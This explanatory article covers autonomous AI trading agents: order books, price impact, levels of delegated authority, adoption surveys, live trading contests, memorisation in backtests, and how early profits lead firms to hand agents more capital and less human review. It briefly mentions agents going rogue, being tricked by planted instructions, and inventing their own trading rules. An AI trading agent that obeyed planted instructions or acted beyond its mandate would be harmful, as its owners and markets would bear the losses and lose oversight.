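# Autonomous trading by AI agents: growing delegation of capital, loss of human oversight, and risk to markets

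## Trading agents and the markets they act in

In autonomous trading, an AI system called a *trading agent* chooses which financial assets to buy and sell and places the orders itself, within any limits its owner has set. This is a form of *algorithmic trading*, which means any trading by computer program, but most algorithmic trading programs only follow rules that people wrote.

Machines took over the mechanics of trading long before any of the judgement. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions. By 2021, when Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill published *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, markets in shares, futures, government bonds and currencies were almost entirely electronic. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) divides this history by how much of the work the machine does. Early systems automated narrow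 rules, machine learning then automated prediction, and agents now automate the steps from reading information to placing the order.

### From a decision to a trade

When an agent running a small fund concludes that the fund holds too much of one company's stock, software has to turn that conclusion into an order that an exchange can execute. The order specifies a side (buy or sell), a number of shares, usually a worst acceptable price, and a time at which it expires. In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of research on trading agents, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) warn against skipping this step and assuming that the agent trades at the day's closing price. Of the 80 trading systems they examined most closely, only 47 came with an account of how orders would execute.

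The order passes the firm's own checks, and often a broker's, before it reaches the exchange. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) describes the path at its derivatives exchange, Eurex, where orders go through network switches to a gateway and then to the *matching engine*, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. When a trade happens, the engine publishes it on the public data feed and sends private messages to the firms involved. The public message usually goes out first, by a median of 7.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for Eurex futures, so the rest of the market tends to learn of a trade slightly before the firms that made it.

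At this point the trade is only a promise. A clearing house typically steps in between the two sides and works out what each owes. *Settlement*, when shares and cash change hands, comes later, on the next business day for US shares. A fast program can open and close a position many times before the first of those trades settles.

### What a large order does to the price

The matching engine works from an *order book*, the list of all unmatched orders. More than half of the world's financial markets use one, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). A trader willing to wait posts a *limit order*, which sets a price and sits in the book. A trader in a hurry sends a *market order*, which executes at once against the orders already there. The *bid* is the highest price any waiting buyer offers, the *ask* is the lowest price any waiting seller will take, and the *spread*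 is the gap between them. The engine fills orders with better prices first and, at equal prices, earlier orders first.

Many of the waiting orders come from *market makers*, firms that post a bid and an ask together. *Orders and the order book*, an explainer by the market maker Optiver, calls this two-way order a quote. The market maker hopes to buy at the bid, sell at the ask and keep the spread. It risks being left with shares it does not want, or trading with someone who knows more about the stock.

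Here is a small invented book for one stock:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $100.05 | | 900 |
| $100.03 | | 600 |
| $100.02 | | 400 |
| $100.00 | 300 | |
| $99.99 | 500 | |
| $99.97 | 700 | |
| $99.94 | 1,000 | |
| $99.90 | 1,500 | |

The bid is $100.00, the ask $100.02 and the spread two cents. The fund's agent sends a market order to sell 2,000 shares. The engine fills 300 at $100.00, then 500 at $99.99, 700 at $99.97 and the last 500 at $99.94. The fund receives $199,944, which is $56 less than if all 2,000 shares had sold at the original bid. The bid has dropped to $99.94 and the spread has widened to eight cents.

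The price drop the order caused is its *price impact*. *Liquidity* is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Gould and colleagues, following the economist Albert Kyle, split it into tightness (how little it costs to buy and promptly sell again), depth (how large an order it takes to move the price) and resiliency (how fast the price recovers afterwards). The table shows the first two, but no order book can show resiliency, because it depends on orders that have not arrived yet.

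The depth in the table can also change at any moment, because traders can cancel waiting orders. If buyers halve every quantity on their side, the same 2,000-share sale goes through all five price levels, and the shortfall grows from $56 to $118.

Large investors therefore cut a big order into small pieces and feed them in over hours or days. The average impact of the whole then follows a surprisingly regular formula, the square-root law:

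I = c × σ × √(Q / V)

Here I is the price move as a fraction of the price, σ is the stock's daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price move), Q is the number of shares in the whole order, V is the total number of shares traded in a day, and c is a constant not far from 1. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the formula on every account trading liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. Across 2,299 stock samples, the measured exponent averaged 0.489, and 0.500 after a correction for small-sample bias. For Apple shares, Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, estimated c at between 0.63 and 0.77, though the study had to infer the large orders from an anonymous data feed.

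If c is 0.7 and daily volatility is 2%, selling 1% of a day's volume moves the price by about 0.14%, and selling 4% moves it by about 0.28%. Selling four times as many shares at twice the impact makes the total cost roughly eight times as large. A strategy that expects to gain 0.15% a trade therefore makes money at the smaller size and loses it at the larger, even though its predictions are just as good. These figures are averages, and the halved order book is a better guide to a bad day.

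*Leverage* means trading with borrowed money, or with derivatives that give the same exposure for a small deposit. Suppose the fund had bought its 2,000 shares at $100 with $50,000 of its own and $150,000 from a lender. Its position is four times its capital, so a 1% fall in the price costs it 4% of that capital. Lenders usually require the borrower's own stake to stay above some fraction of the position. If that fraction is 20%, the fund reaches it when the price has fallen 6.25%, to $93.75. It must then find more cash or sell to whatever buyers remain. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) says that AI-driven strategies could make this sort of forced selling worse if many firms held similar positions.

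### Three kinds of automated trader

The programs that send these orders differ most in where their decision rule comes from.

| | Fixed-rule algorithm | Learned policy | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Prices, the order book, current holdings | The same, as numbers, with other predictive signals | News, company filings and social media posts, as well as prices and holdings |
| What comes out | An order | An order or a position size | An order, a target position, or new trading code |
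| Time per decision | Nanoseconds to milliseconds | Microseconds to tens of milliseconds | About a second to several minutes, longer for elaborate planning |
| Who wrote the rule | A programmer | A training process, from data and a goal that people chose | Nobody line by line: a developer trained the model and a user instructs it in ordinary language |

A fixed rule can be as simple as "sell 200 shares a minute until 12,000 are gone", and a program can apply it very quickly. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on specialised chips for language models, gives the record for the quickest trading reaction as 13.9 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), measured from the last bit of market data the decision needs to the first bit of the outgoing order. Light travels about four metres in that time. The program ran on a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire for a single task. Such speed matters in *high-frequency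 trading*, which depends on reacting within microseconds or milliseconds, because exchanges process orders one at a time. In 2015 data from the London Stock Exchange, Aquilina and colleagues found that firms raced to trade on an outdated price about once a minute in each large British stock. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds.

Learned systems replace the hand-written rule with one that a computer fits to data, and the method that goes furthest is *reinforcement learning*. At each step the program observes the state of the market and its own holdings, takes an action such as buying 100 shares, and receives a reward, which is a number measuring how well that turned out. A *policy* is the mapping from states to actions. Training adjusts the policy, over a very large number of trials, so as to raise the expected value of

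R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, give a common choice of reward for trading, the return divided by the volatility. A 1% gain scores 1 when volatility is 1%, but only 0.25 when volatility is 4%, so the policy learns to hold less when prices swing.

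People choose the reward, and the trading program learns which behaviour earns it, partly through exploration, which means making trades whose outcome it cannot yet predict. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, trained such programs in a simulated market calibrated to ten US stocks. The programs started with no knowledge of how prices formed. They learned to commit a smaller share of their money as their portfolios grew, because their own orders moved the price, but they cut back less than a perfectly informed trader would have. When many programs trained at once, they did worse, because each one's exploratory trades added noise to the prices the others were learning from.

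Many learned systems only forecast and leave the trading to a rule. *Fine-Tuning an Order-Flow Foundation Model for Sub-Second Forecasting* (2026) describes a model that predicts price moves less than a second ahead and needs about 10 milliseconds per forecast on one graphics chip, not counting network delay. The model did predict price moves, but they were smaller than the cost of trading on them. In April 2025 the Bank of England reported that the trading firms and hedge funds using neural networks mostly ran them inside rules-based systems with a person involved.

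An *LLM agent* is built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It gathers information, looks up its records of earlier trades, reasons in words about what to do, and acts through software tools. It then repeats the cycle, taking the result into account. The user steers it with written instructions, so a phrase like "avoid large losses" becomes part of the decision rule, and its meaning in a given market depends on the model.

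Trading agents take time to reason. *Exstill* cites a simulated high-frequency benchmark in which a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) needed 0.71 to 1.30 seconds per decision, and faster answers earned more even when they were somewhat worse. Systems in which several models confer are far slower. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source system in which models playing analysts, traders and risk managers debate each trade. Even in its fastest configuration, the median decision took more than four minutes. *QuantHarness* (2025), which describes another such system, acknowledges that its model calls and tools can take longer than a one-minute trading opportunity lasts.

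0.71 seconds is about 50 million times as long as 13.9 nanoseconds, and no foreseeable speed-up of language models closes that gap. Simpler code does the microsecond trading, so Xia and colleagues advise keeping the language model out of the path of urgent orders. But an agent can write that simpler code, tune its settings, or decide when to switch it on. In the research they survey, a model turns an idea about the market into a program, runs it in an isolated environment, tests it on past prices and revises it based on the results. They also sketch a controller that classifies the state of the market and picks which component should act, handing over to fast automatic stops when prices swing sharply. An agent that deliberates for four minutes may therefore start a program that makes thousands of decisions a second.

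### The ladder of autonomy

How an agent reasons is a separate matter from what its owner lets it do. Four arrangements cover most of the range, and the 2,000-share sale looks different under each:

1. The system recommends. It suggests selling, and a person decides and places the order.
2. The system acts after approval. It prepares the order, and nothing reaches the exchange until a person agrees. This is a *human in the loop*.
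3. The system acts within limits. It sells without asking, provided the order stays under, say, $250,000 and uses no borrowed money. A person watches and can step in afterwards, which makes this a *human on the loop*.
4. The system acts broadly alone. It decides what to trade, how much, how fast and with how much leverage, and people look mainly at the results.

Strictly, only the upper two rungs involve a trading agent acting on its own authority, and the boundary between them is not sharp. A $250,000 limit tightly constrains a fund worth $1 million but hardly constrains one worth $300,000. Gong also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and expects "bounded autonomy", meaning supervised assistants and tightly constrained execution, to be the norm in the near term. But the use of trading agents is growing. In April 2025 the Bank of England saw no sign that autonomous AI trading models were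 in widespread use. Wang and Saxena note that by September 2026 the US retail broker Robinhood was reporting more than 150,000 accounts set up for trading by agents.

An agent's *mandate* has two parts: the capital it may use and the decisions it may take without approval. An owner can increase either one alone. More capital means larger orders, which can move the price further through the order book even when the agent's judgement is no worse than before. More authority means fewer people see trades before they happen, including those a lender forces on a borrower when prices fall. How does increasing both together affect the firm that delegates and everyone else in the market?

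## What AI agents are allowed to trade today, and how they have performed

Few financial firms let AI agents trade on their own. The fullest count is in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England's survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which asked about agents in detail. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the percentages, and the right-hand column of the table shows the approximate number of firms.

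| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for some actions | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy and little live human involvement | 2% | 2 |

Many firms appear in more than one row. The figures also cover all of a financial firm's activities, not only trading. Office and coding agents were the most common kinds, and a firm whose agent edits software within preset rules counts toward the 46%, as does one whose agent sends orders to an exchange. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive work such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

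This survey relies on what firms reported about themselves, and firms keen on AI may have been more likely to finish a long questionnaire about it. It also counts each firm once, whatever its size, so the two firms with broadly autonomous agents could be delegating anything from a few thousand pounds to a few billion.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is 58% of all firms, against 2% in the British survey. Most of the gap probably comes from different meanings of "autonomy". By a loose standard, an agent that carries out preset actions is autonomous, and nearly half the British firms had one. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises a global survey in which over half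 of firms were experimenting with agents and about 21% had got beyond a pilot. Burges Salmon thinks the 21% are mostly financial technology companies whose agents do narrow, repeatable tasks.

### Inside trading firms

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is a private body that market firms set up to improve trading practice. Its paper *AI in Trading* (2026), which draws on discussions with members, describes AI that is mostly used in small parts of larger systems. The most common use is to forecast prices, trading volumes or liquidity and pass the forecast to an ordinary trading program. Firms also use AI to read documents, turn a client's chat message into a trade ticket, and choose which exchange should get an order.

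One of its illustrations is a currency dealer that streams prices to clients. A language model reads news, central bank data and analyst reports, and condenses them into a signal. Other models combine that signal with market data to predict prices, separate algorithms decide how to quote and trade, and automatic checks limit the size and price of every order. Because the language model is slow, the dealer keeps it several steps away from the market. As of February 2026, FMSB was not aware of any firm using generative AI, which includes language models, to trade directly, and it had seen no trading system running without human supervision.

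FMSB's members have an interest in this account, since it supports their view that existing controls are mostly adequate. But it is consistent with the British survey and with what the largest firms say about themselves. In November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. The professional traders in St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, who also have an interest in the question, expected to keep their jobs for a while, citing the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships.

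Some funds do rely on software for their main investment decisions. Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, opened one in July 2024 with about $2 billion, and Bloomberg reported at the time that it would base its decisions primarily on machine learning. This is consistent with the later *Financial Times* report if people supervise the model's proposals, which would put the fund on a middle rung of the ladder of autonomy. A much smaller, publicly traded fund, the AI Powered Equity ETF, picks US stocks with software originally built on IBM's Watson. It started in October 2017 and held roughly $100 million in 2025. From its launch to 2025, it returned less than the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

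Neither fund is an LLM agent with its own brokerage account. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* describes three large hedge fund managers adding AI to research and operations. Most of the growth in professional use seems to be in these areas.

### Retail accounts

Individuals have gone further than institutions in letting AI agents trade. Robinhood counted more than 150,000 agent accounts by September 2026, far more than the two British firms, but a small number compared with the roughly 27 million funded customers it had reported a year earlier. The count covers accounts opened, some of which may hold little money or never trade.

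Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* lists several of the products. They restrict agents in different ways:

- Robinhood gives the agent a ring-fenced account, separate from the customer's other holdings.
- Bybit, a crypto exchange, also keeps the agent's trading apart from the client's main balance.
- ThinkMarkets, a broker, has an agent called ChelseaAI that can place trades but cannot touch client funds.
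- The broker moomoo has a tool that turns plain-English instructions into orders in five markets.

Coinbase, a large US crypto exchange, launched its own service, Coinbase for Agents, in June 2026. Most of the products on Finance Magnates' list connect to the customer's AI model through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. The protocol gives models a common way to use outside software, so a broker that supports it does not need to build a separate connection for each model.

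A ring-fence limits how much capital an agent can trade, but the agent may still be free to decide what to buy, how often and at what price. If a customer with $20,000 puts $1,000 into the agent's account, and the account cannot borrow, the agent can lose at most $1,000. The customer can raise that limit by moving in more money, such as another $5,000 after a good week.

Barring an agent from withdrawing money makes theft harder, for instance by someone who tricks the agent with a planted instruction, but it doesn't prevent losses from bad trading. If an agent trades its whole balance each time and each round trip costs 0.3% in spread and fees, 100 round trips that break even before costs will lose 26% of the money without a single withdrawal.

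### Trading with real money

The best-known public test of LLM agents with real money is Alpha Arena, a series of contests that the start-up Nof1 began in October 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, until 3 November. The models traded perpetual futures on Bitcoin and five other cryptocurrencies, and could use leverage. Perpetual futures are derivatives that track an asset's price and never expire. Each model received the same instructions and stream of prices and indicators, but no news, and placed its own orders without human approval.

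| Model | Final return | Trades |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | +22.3% | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | +4.9% | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | −30.8% | 38 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | −45.3% | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −56.7% | 238 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | −62.7% | 116 |

Together the six lost 28% of their $60,000. Even Qwen lost money on about 70% of its trades, but a few large gains made up for its many small losses. The two busiest traders finished last, probably partly because of trading costs. Hyperliquid's basic fee for an order that executes at once was 0.045% of the position's value. At ten times leverage, opening and closing a position therefore cost 0.9% of the trader's own money in it.

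Nof1 ran a second round over about two weeks in late November and early December 2025, this time on contracts that tracked US technology shares. Eight models each traded under four sets of rules: a new baseline, one that pushed the models towards restraint, one that showed them how their rivals were doing, and one that required high leverage. Six of the 32 accounts, which started with $10,000 each, finished with a profit. An experimental version of xAI's Grok 4.20 was the only model to make a profit across its four accounts combined, gaining about 12%.

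Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are a weak guide to how current ones would trade. A more capable model isn't necessarily a better trader. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 language models for 50 days on live prices from the stock market and a prediction market. Models that ranked high on LMArena, a popular chatbot leaderboard, did not get better trading results.

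DX Research Group (DXRG), a company that builds trading agents, carried out a much larger live run. Its *Response to Consultation* describes 21 days of trading that began in February 2026. DXRG submitted the paper to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The run had 3,505 blockchain accounts, each with its own agent and its owner's money. Together, the accounts held more than 5,000 ether (a cryptocurrency). Owners wrote a strategy in ordinary language and adjusted some settings, and the agents chose the trades within a market of 12 assets. Owners could pause the agent, withdraw uninvested money, or order an emergency sale.

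DXRG's software called the agents about 7.5 million times, or roughly once every 14 minutes for each account. About one call in 25 led to an action on the blockchain, and trading volume totaled $20 million. Of the valid transactions the agents submitted, 99.9% settled.

That last figure measures only whether transactions settled, and it excludes anything the system's own checks rejected. A transaction can settle correctly and still be a bad trade, and DXRG makes no claim about investment performance. If the operator's account is accurate, the run is good evidence that thousands of agents can hold real money and send valid orders for three weeks, but it does not show that their owners were better off.

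In a test before the launch, DXRG moved a statement about trading fees, unchanged, to an earlier place in the text that the agents read. The share of agents that cited fees in their reasoning rose from 3% to 74%. In another test, many agents invented rules for when to sell, apparently because they treated their own earlier reasoning as binding. A set of changes that included presenting that reasoning as background cut the invented rules from 57% to 3% in the affected group. Alpha Arena ranked six models under one set of instructions. If moving one statement can matter this much, a different prompt could well have changed their order.

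### Luck, skill and the direction of the market

Investors usually separate the sources of a return with a simple equation:

r = α + βm + ε

Here r is the account's return over some period, which is the only one of these quantities a contest reports, and m is the market's return. β (beta) is how strongly the account moves with the market, so an account with three times leverage on the whole market has a β of about 3. α (alpha) is skill, meaning what the trader's choices add on average, and ε is luck.

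The first Alpha Arena shows how much βm can matter over a short period. Bitcoin was at about $107,000 when the contest started, rose to about $115,000 by 27 October, and was back near $107,000 at the end. DeepSeek's model held leveraged bets on rising prices. Its account more than doubled as prices rose, which would have looked like exceptional skill to anyone judging it on 27 October. By the end, the account had fallen by about half from its peak, losing nearly all of the gain.

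Leverage makes such a round trip worse than it looks. If a price rises 8% and then returns to where it began, the fall is 7.4%. An account that sets its exposure to three times its value at the start of each leg gains 24%, then loses 22.2%, and ends down 3.6% even though the price is back where it started.

The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by large technology companies, ended the two weeks of the second round higher, so the market's direction does not explain the losses. Bad luck is harder to rule out, because the 32 accounts were far from independent. Each of the eight models ran four accounts, trading the same stocks over the same days. If each model had an even chance of making money, the chance that no more than one would do so is about 3.5%, and even that assumes the models did not share the same bets. Treating all 32 accounts as independent would give a misleadingly low chance, about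 1 in 3,700, that six or fewer would make money. Most likely, the typical model lost money after costs, but how much of the loss would recur is quite uncertain.

The six returns in the first contest averaged −28%, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of about 35 percentage points. Qwen, the winner, finished 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If six traders have identical skill and their results follow a bell curve, the best of them will on average finish about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so Qwen's lead was only slightly bigger than chance alone would produce. Qwen may have been the better trader, but 43 trades in under three weeks are too few to establish that.

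The more traders there are, the higher the best return is likely to be by luck alone. Among 32 independent and equally skilled traders, the best will on average finish about two standard deviations above the mean. If the traders have no skill and their returns average zero with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the best will gain about 40%, and that is usually the account people hear about.

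### Why backtests flatter language models

Live contests are short, so most claims that an agent can trade rest on *backtests*, which run a strategy on past prices to see what it would have earned. Backtests have always been prone to misleading results, because a researcher who tries 200 rules on the same ten years of data will find one that did well by chance. Xia and colleagues found that many backtests also leave out how the orders would execute.

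Language models add a worse problem, because their training data may already include what happened. A model is trained on text written up to some date, its *knowledge cutoff*. Suppose a researcher tests a model with a 2025 cutoff by asking whether to hold airline shares in mid-February 2020, and supplies only prices and news up to that day. The model has still been trained on thousands of later articles about the pandemic and the collapse in air travel. If it sells, nobody can tell whether it reasoned well from the information supplied or drew on those later articles. A traditional trading rule with two or three settings can also fit the past too closely, but it has no stored account of 2020 to draw on.

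In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked language models for economic figures, stock returns and headlines from before their training cutoff, and found that the models could often recall the exact numbers. Telling a model to ignore anything after a given date did not stop it from forecasting as accurately as if it were recalling the answer. Removing company names gave little protection, because the models were very good at identifying companies from small clues.

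A direct check is to test the same trading system on periods before and after its model's knowledge cutoff. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for several published LLM trading agents in *Profit Mirage*, and the agents' impressive returns largely vanished after the cutoff. A change in market conditions could explain a drop in any single comparison, but it is a less convincing explanation when the profits of several systems fade after their models' cutoffs.

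The clean solution is to test agents only on dates after their models' training data ends. *StockBench* (2025), by Chen, Yao and colleagues, did this with several months of US stock trading, giving agents prices, company fundamentals and news day by day. Most agents struggled to beat buying and holding the stocks, though several did better, with smaller losses along the way. These results are better than Alpha Arena's, perhaps because the agents traded ordinary shares once a day instead of leveraged contracts every few minutes.

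Testing a model only on prices from after its training cutoff rules out most of the available data. A conventional strategy can be tested on decades of prices, including several crashes, while a model released six months ago has perhaps a year of prices that were not in its training data. That year cannot be used for a clean test of a successor with a later cutoff. An agent's owner is therefore likely to have to choose between a long test on prices the model may have memorised and a short test whose results may be due to luck.

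DXRG suggests that firms label every result with the setting it came from: simulation, replay of past data, paper trading (live prices but no money), shadow running alongside a real system, or live trading with limits. This is sensible because a firm needs to know which setting produced a reported 40% gain before it gives the agent more money.

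## Why early profits lead firms to hand over more capital

When an agent earns 12% in a year of trading $10 million, keeping its capital at that level can look wasteful, because the same strategy seems likely to earn ten times as much on $100 million. The risk is that a series of increases, each sensible given the latest results, leaves the firm depending on an agent it would never have trusted with so much at the start.

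The full sequence has seven steps:

1. The firm runs a pilot, in which the agent trades a small sum and a person approves each order.
2. The pilot makes money for some months.
3. The firm adds capital.
4. Reviewers have rejected almost nothing, so the firm lets routine orders through without approval, and later larger ones.
5. Rivals see the profits, or lose clients because of them, and start agents of their own.
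6. Human traders whose results look poor beside the agent's lose their budgets and then their jobs.
7. Stopping the agent now means selling large positions and rebuilding a desk from people who have left the business.

A firm can stop delegating capital to AI agents at any step, but stopping is harder later on. It can end a pilot in an afternoon, but by step 7 it has no staff left who could take over managing the money.

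### Two funds that grew

Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017) describes the best-documented case. Engineers at Man Group, a large London hedge fund company, built a machine-learning system that did well in simulations but whose trades they could not explain. Man usually moved a promising idea from testing to real money within weeks, but it distrusted this system and kept it in testing until 2014. That year Nick Granger, a portfolio manager, gave it a small part of the money he managed, "then more, then more again". The system made a profit at each step. By 2015 AI was earning about half the profits of AHL Dimension, one of Man's biggest funds, while controlling only a small share of its assets. In 2017 Granger became chief investment officer of AHL, the unit that runs the fund.

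AHL Dimension's assets more than quintupled between the start of 2014 and September 2017, to $5.1 billion. The fund gained only about 15% in the three years to June 2017, so most of the growth must have been new money rather than profit. Clients noticed that this return was still almost double the hedge fund average.

Man kept people involved as it added capital. Engineers capped the system's exposure, and a person examined unusual trades before they went through. The system is also a success, and magazines don't run features on trading ideas that fail. According to *Quant hedge fund of the year*, a profile of AHL, fewer than one in ten of the unit's ideas got past test trading.

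Bridgewater's AI fund grew faster. The firm began testing the strategy in late 2023 with about $100 million from its main fund (Basak, 2024, *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*). In July 2024, at most nine months later, it opened the new fund with $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients, about twenty times the test amount. By mid-2026 the fund managed about $4.5 billion (Sen, 2026, *Bridgewater’s flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility*).

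Both firms used machine-learning systems inside large organisations, and at Bridgewater people still helped manage risk and execute trades. Neither case involves an LLM agent with its own mandate. Direct evidence that firms escalate in this way with AI agents would require records that follow many firms from their pilots onwards, with the capital, approvals and results at each stage. No such records are public. Robinhood's count of agent accounts does not include whether customers deposit more after a good month, and data on that would make the first three steps easy to test.

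### Hall's argument that the process feeds itself

Jonathan Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, explained in his speech *Monsters in the deep?* why the sequence might not stop by itself. He described a hypothetical neural network, "Val", that trades on the gap between an asset's price and its fair value. Its developers train it on past prices and all readable economic data, then add measures of its risk and profit, and limits that force it out of losing positions. Managers fine-tune it by choosing between pairs of outputs.

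Markets then stay calm for a long time. Val takes in more data than human traders can and adjusts its prices sooner, so it earns more and attracts more capital. The human traders run short of capital and leave the market. Hall called this "an autocatalytic process", a term from chemistry for a reaction whose products speed it up.

Profits alone would take a very long time to produce this result. If an agent with 1% of a firm's capital earns 12% a year, the human traders earn 8%, and each keeps its profits, the agent needs about 126 years to reach half of the total. If the firm instead doubles the agent's share after each good year, the agent has 64% of the capital after six good years. Hall's process therefore depends on managers continuing to move money to the agent, and on how they interpret its results.

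Hall had watched something similar happen. Early in his career, traders competed to react first to economic data such as non-farm payrolls, the monthly US employment figure. He would prepare several trades before the release and rush to execute the one that fitted the number. By 2024, he said, no sensible person believed they could make money that way, because machines were so much faster.

That example is real but narrow, because speed decided who won and the winning programs mostly followed fixed rules. Speed matters much less in judging what a company or a bond is worth, so human traders could remain competitive there for much longer. Hall presented Val as a thought experiment, said he saw nothing like it in the market at the time, and called trading firms "rightly cautious".

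Pressure to adopt agents could also come from outside the firm, though this is speculation for now. On a panel published as the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky relayed an emergency doctor's guess that insurers might demand AI second opinions within a year. Kedrosky could imagine the same happening with portfolio decisions, so that failing to consult an AI would count as a risk. If clients came to expect firms to consult AI, a firm would find it harder to stop.

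### What a trial can prove

Managers often judge a strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*. O'Connor's *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio* defines this as the average return above what cash earns, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. An account that beats cash by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.

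This leads to a simple test for luck, which *Linking backtesting with multiple testing* takes from the finance researchers Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu:

t = S × √T

Here S is the annual Sharpe ratio, T is the length of the record in years, and t is the average return divided by its standard error. A common threshold is t = 2, which a strategy with no edge reaches by luck about 2% of the time. Rearranging the formula shows that a trial needs (2/S)² years to reach this threshold.

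| Annual Sharpe ratio | Years to reach t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 16 |

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has only an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2 within four years.

Few firms will wait that long. In nine months, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 reaches a t-statistic of about 0.87 on average, which luck alone could easily produce. Bridgewater's pilot would have been far too short to test skill, but Basak's sources described it as a way to make sure the technology worked, and the firm also had years of research to draw on.

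Waiting for a track record is harder with LLM agents because developers replace their models every few months. A new model may trade differently from the old one, so strictly a firm that switches should start the record again. In practice, the firm will probably credit the new model with some of the old one's record, which may be a mistake.

The best of several pilots may just be lucky, as in a trading contest. If a firm tries 20 agents and none has any edge, there is a 37% chance that at least one reaches a t-statistic of 2. In a set of slides, Harvey (2015) showed a trading record with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a t-statistic of 2.91, equivalent to about eight and a half years of returns. The record was one of 200 random series with an average return of zero. After he corrected for the number of series, none was statistically significant.

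According to a formula cited in *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026), a backtest has to cover about 2 ln(N)/S² years to keep the best of N worthless strategies from showing a Sharpe ratio of S through luck alone. For a Sharpe ratio of 1, that is 4.6 years with 10 strategies and 10.6 years with 200. Practitioners often use a cruder correction and cut the backtest's Sharpe ratio by half, as Harvey and Liu (2015) note in *Backtesting*. Halving the ratio quadruples the live trading time needed to distinguish a strategy from luck, from four years to 16 for an advertised Sharpe ratio of 1.

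Firms that trade more often gather data on their strategies sooner. Suppose the average profit on a trade is 2% of the standard deviation of a single trade's profit. A firm then needs 10,000 trades to reach a t-statistic of 2, which takes 40 years at one trade a day but only 100 trading days at 100 trades a day. A high-frequency firm can therefore find out within months whether it has an edge in the current market.

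But all 10,000 of those trades come from the same five months, mostly from ordinary days. If many of them win or lose together, they provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent trades. *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* (2018) warns that estimated Sharpe ratios are very sensitive to small samples and are distorted by correlation between returns in successive periods.

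### A losing strategy with a good record

Short trials are worst at revealing the risk of rare, large losses. Suppose a strategy gains 1% in 98% of months and loses 60% in the other 2%. It loses an average of 0.22% a month (0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60%), so no firm should run it. Yet 62% of two-year trials (0.98²⁴) would end without a losing month.

Suppose the firm starts with $10 million, takes out the profits as they come, and doubles the capital after each clean six months.

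| Half-year | Capital | Profit if all six months are good | Cost of one bad month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $0.6 million | $6 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $1.2 million | $12 million |
| 3 | $40 million | $2.4 million | $24 million |
| 4 | $80 million | $4.8 million | $48 million |
| 5 | $160 million | | $96 million |

After two good years, the firm has earned $9 million and has $160 million in the strategy. The next bad month costs it $96 million, more than ten times its total profit. If the firm had kept the capital at $10 million, it would have earned $2.4 million and then lost $6 million. The strategy is equally bad in both cases, but by repeatedly doubling its capital, the firm added most of the money shortly before the loss.

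An early bad month would have cost the firm less than a later one. In the first six months, it would lose $6 million and end the trial, but the chance of one in that period is only 11%. The trial would have to run for more than 12 years to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad month.

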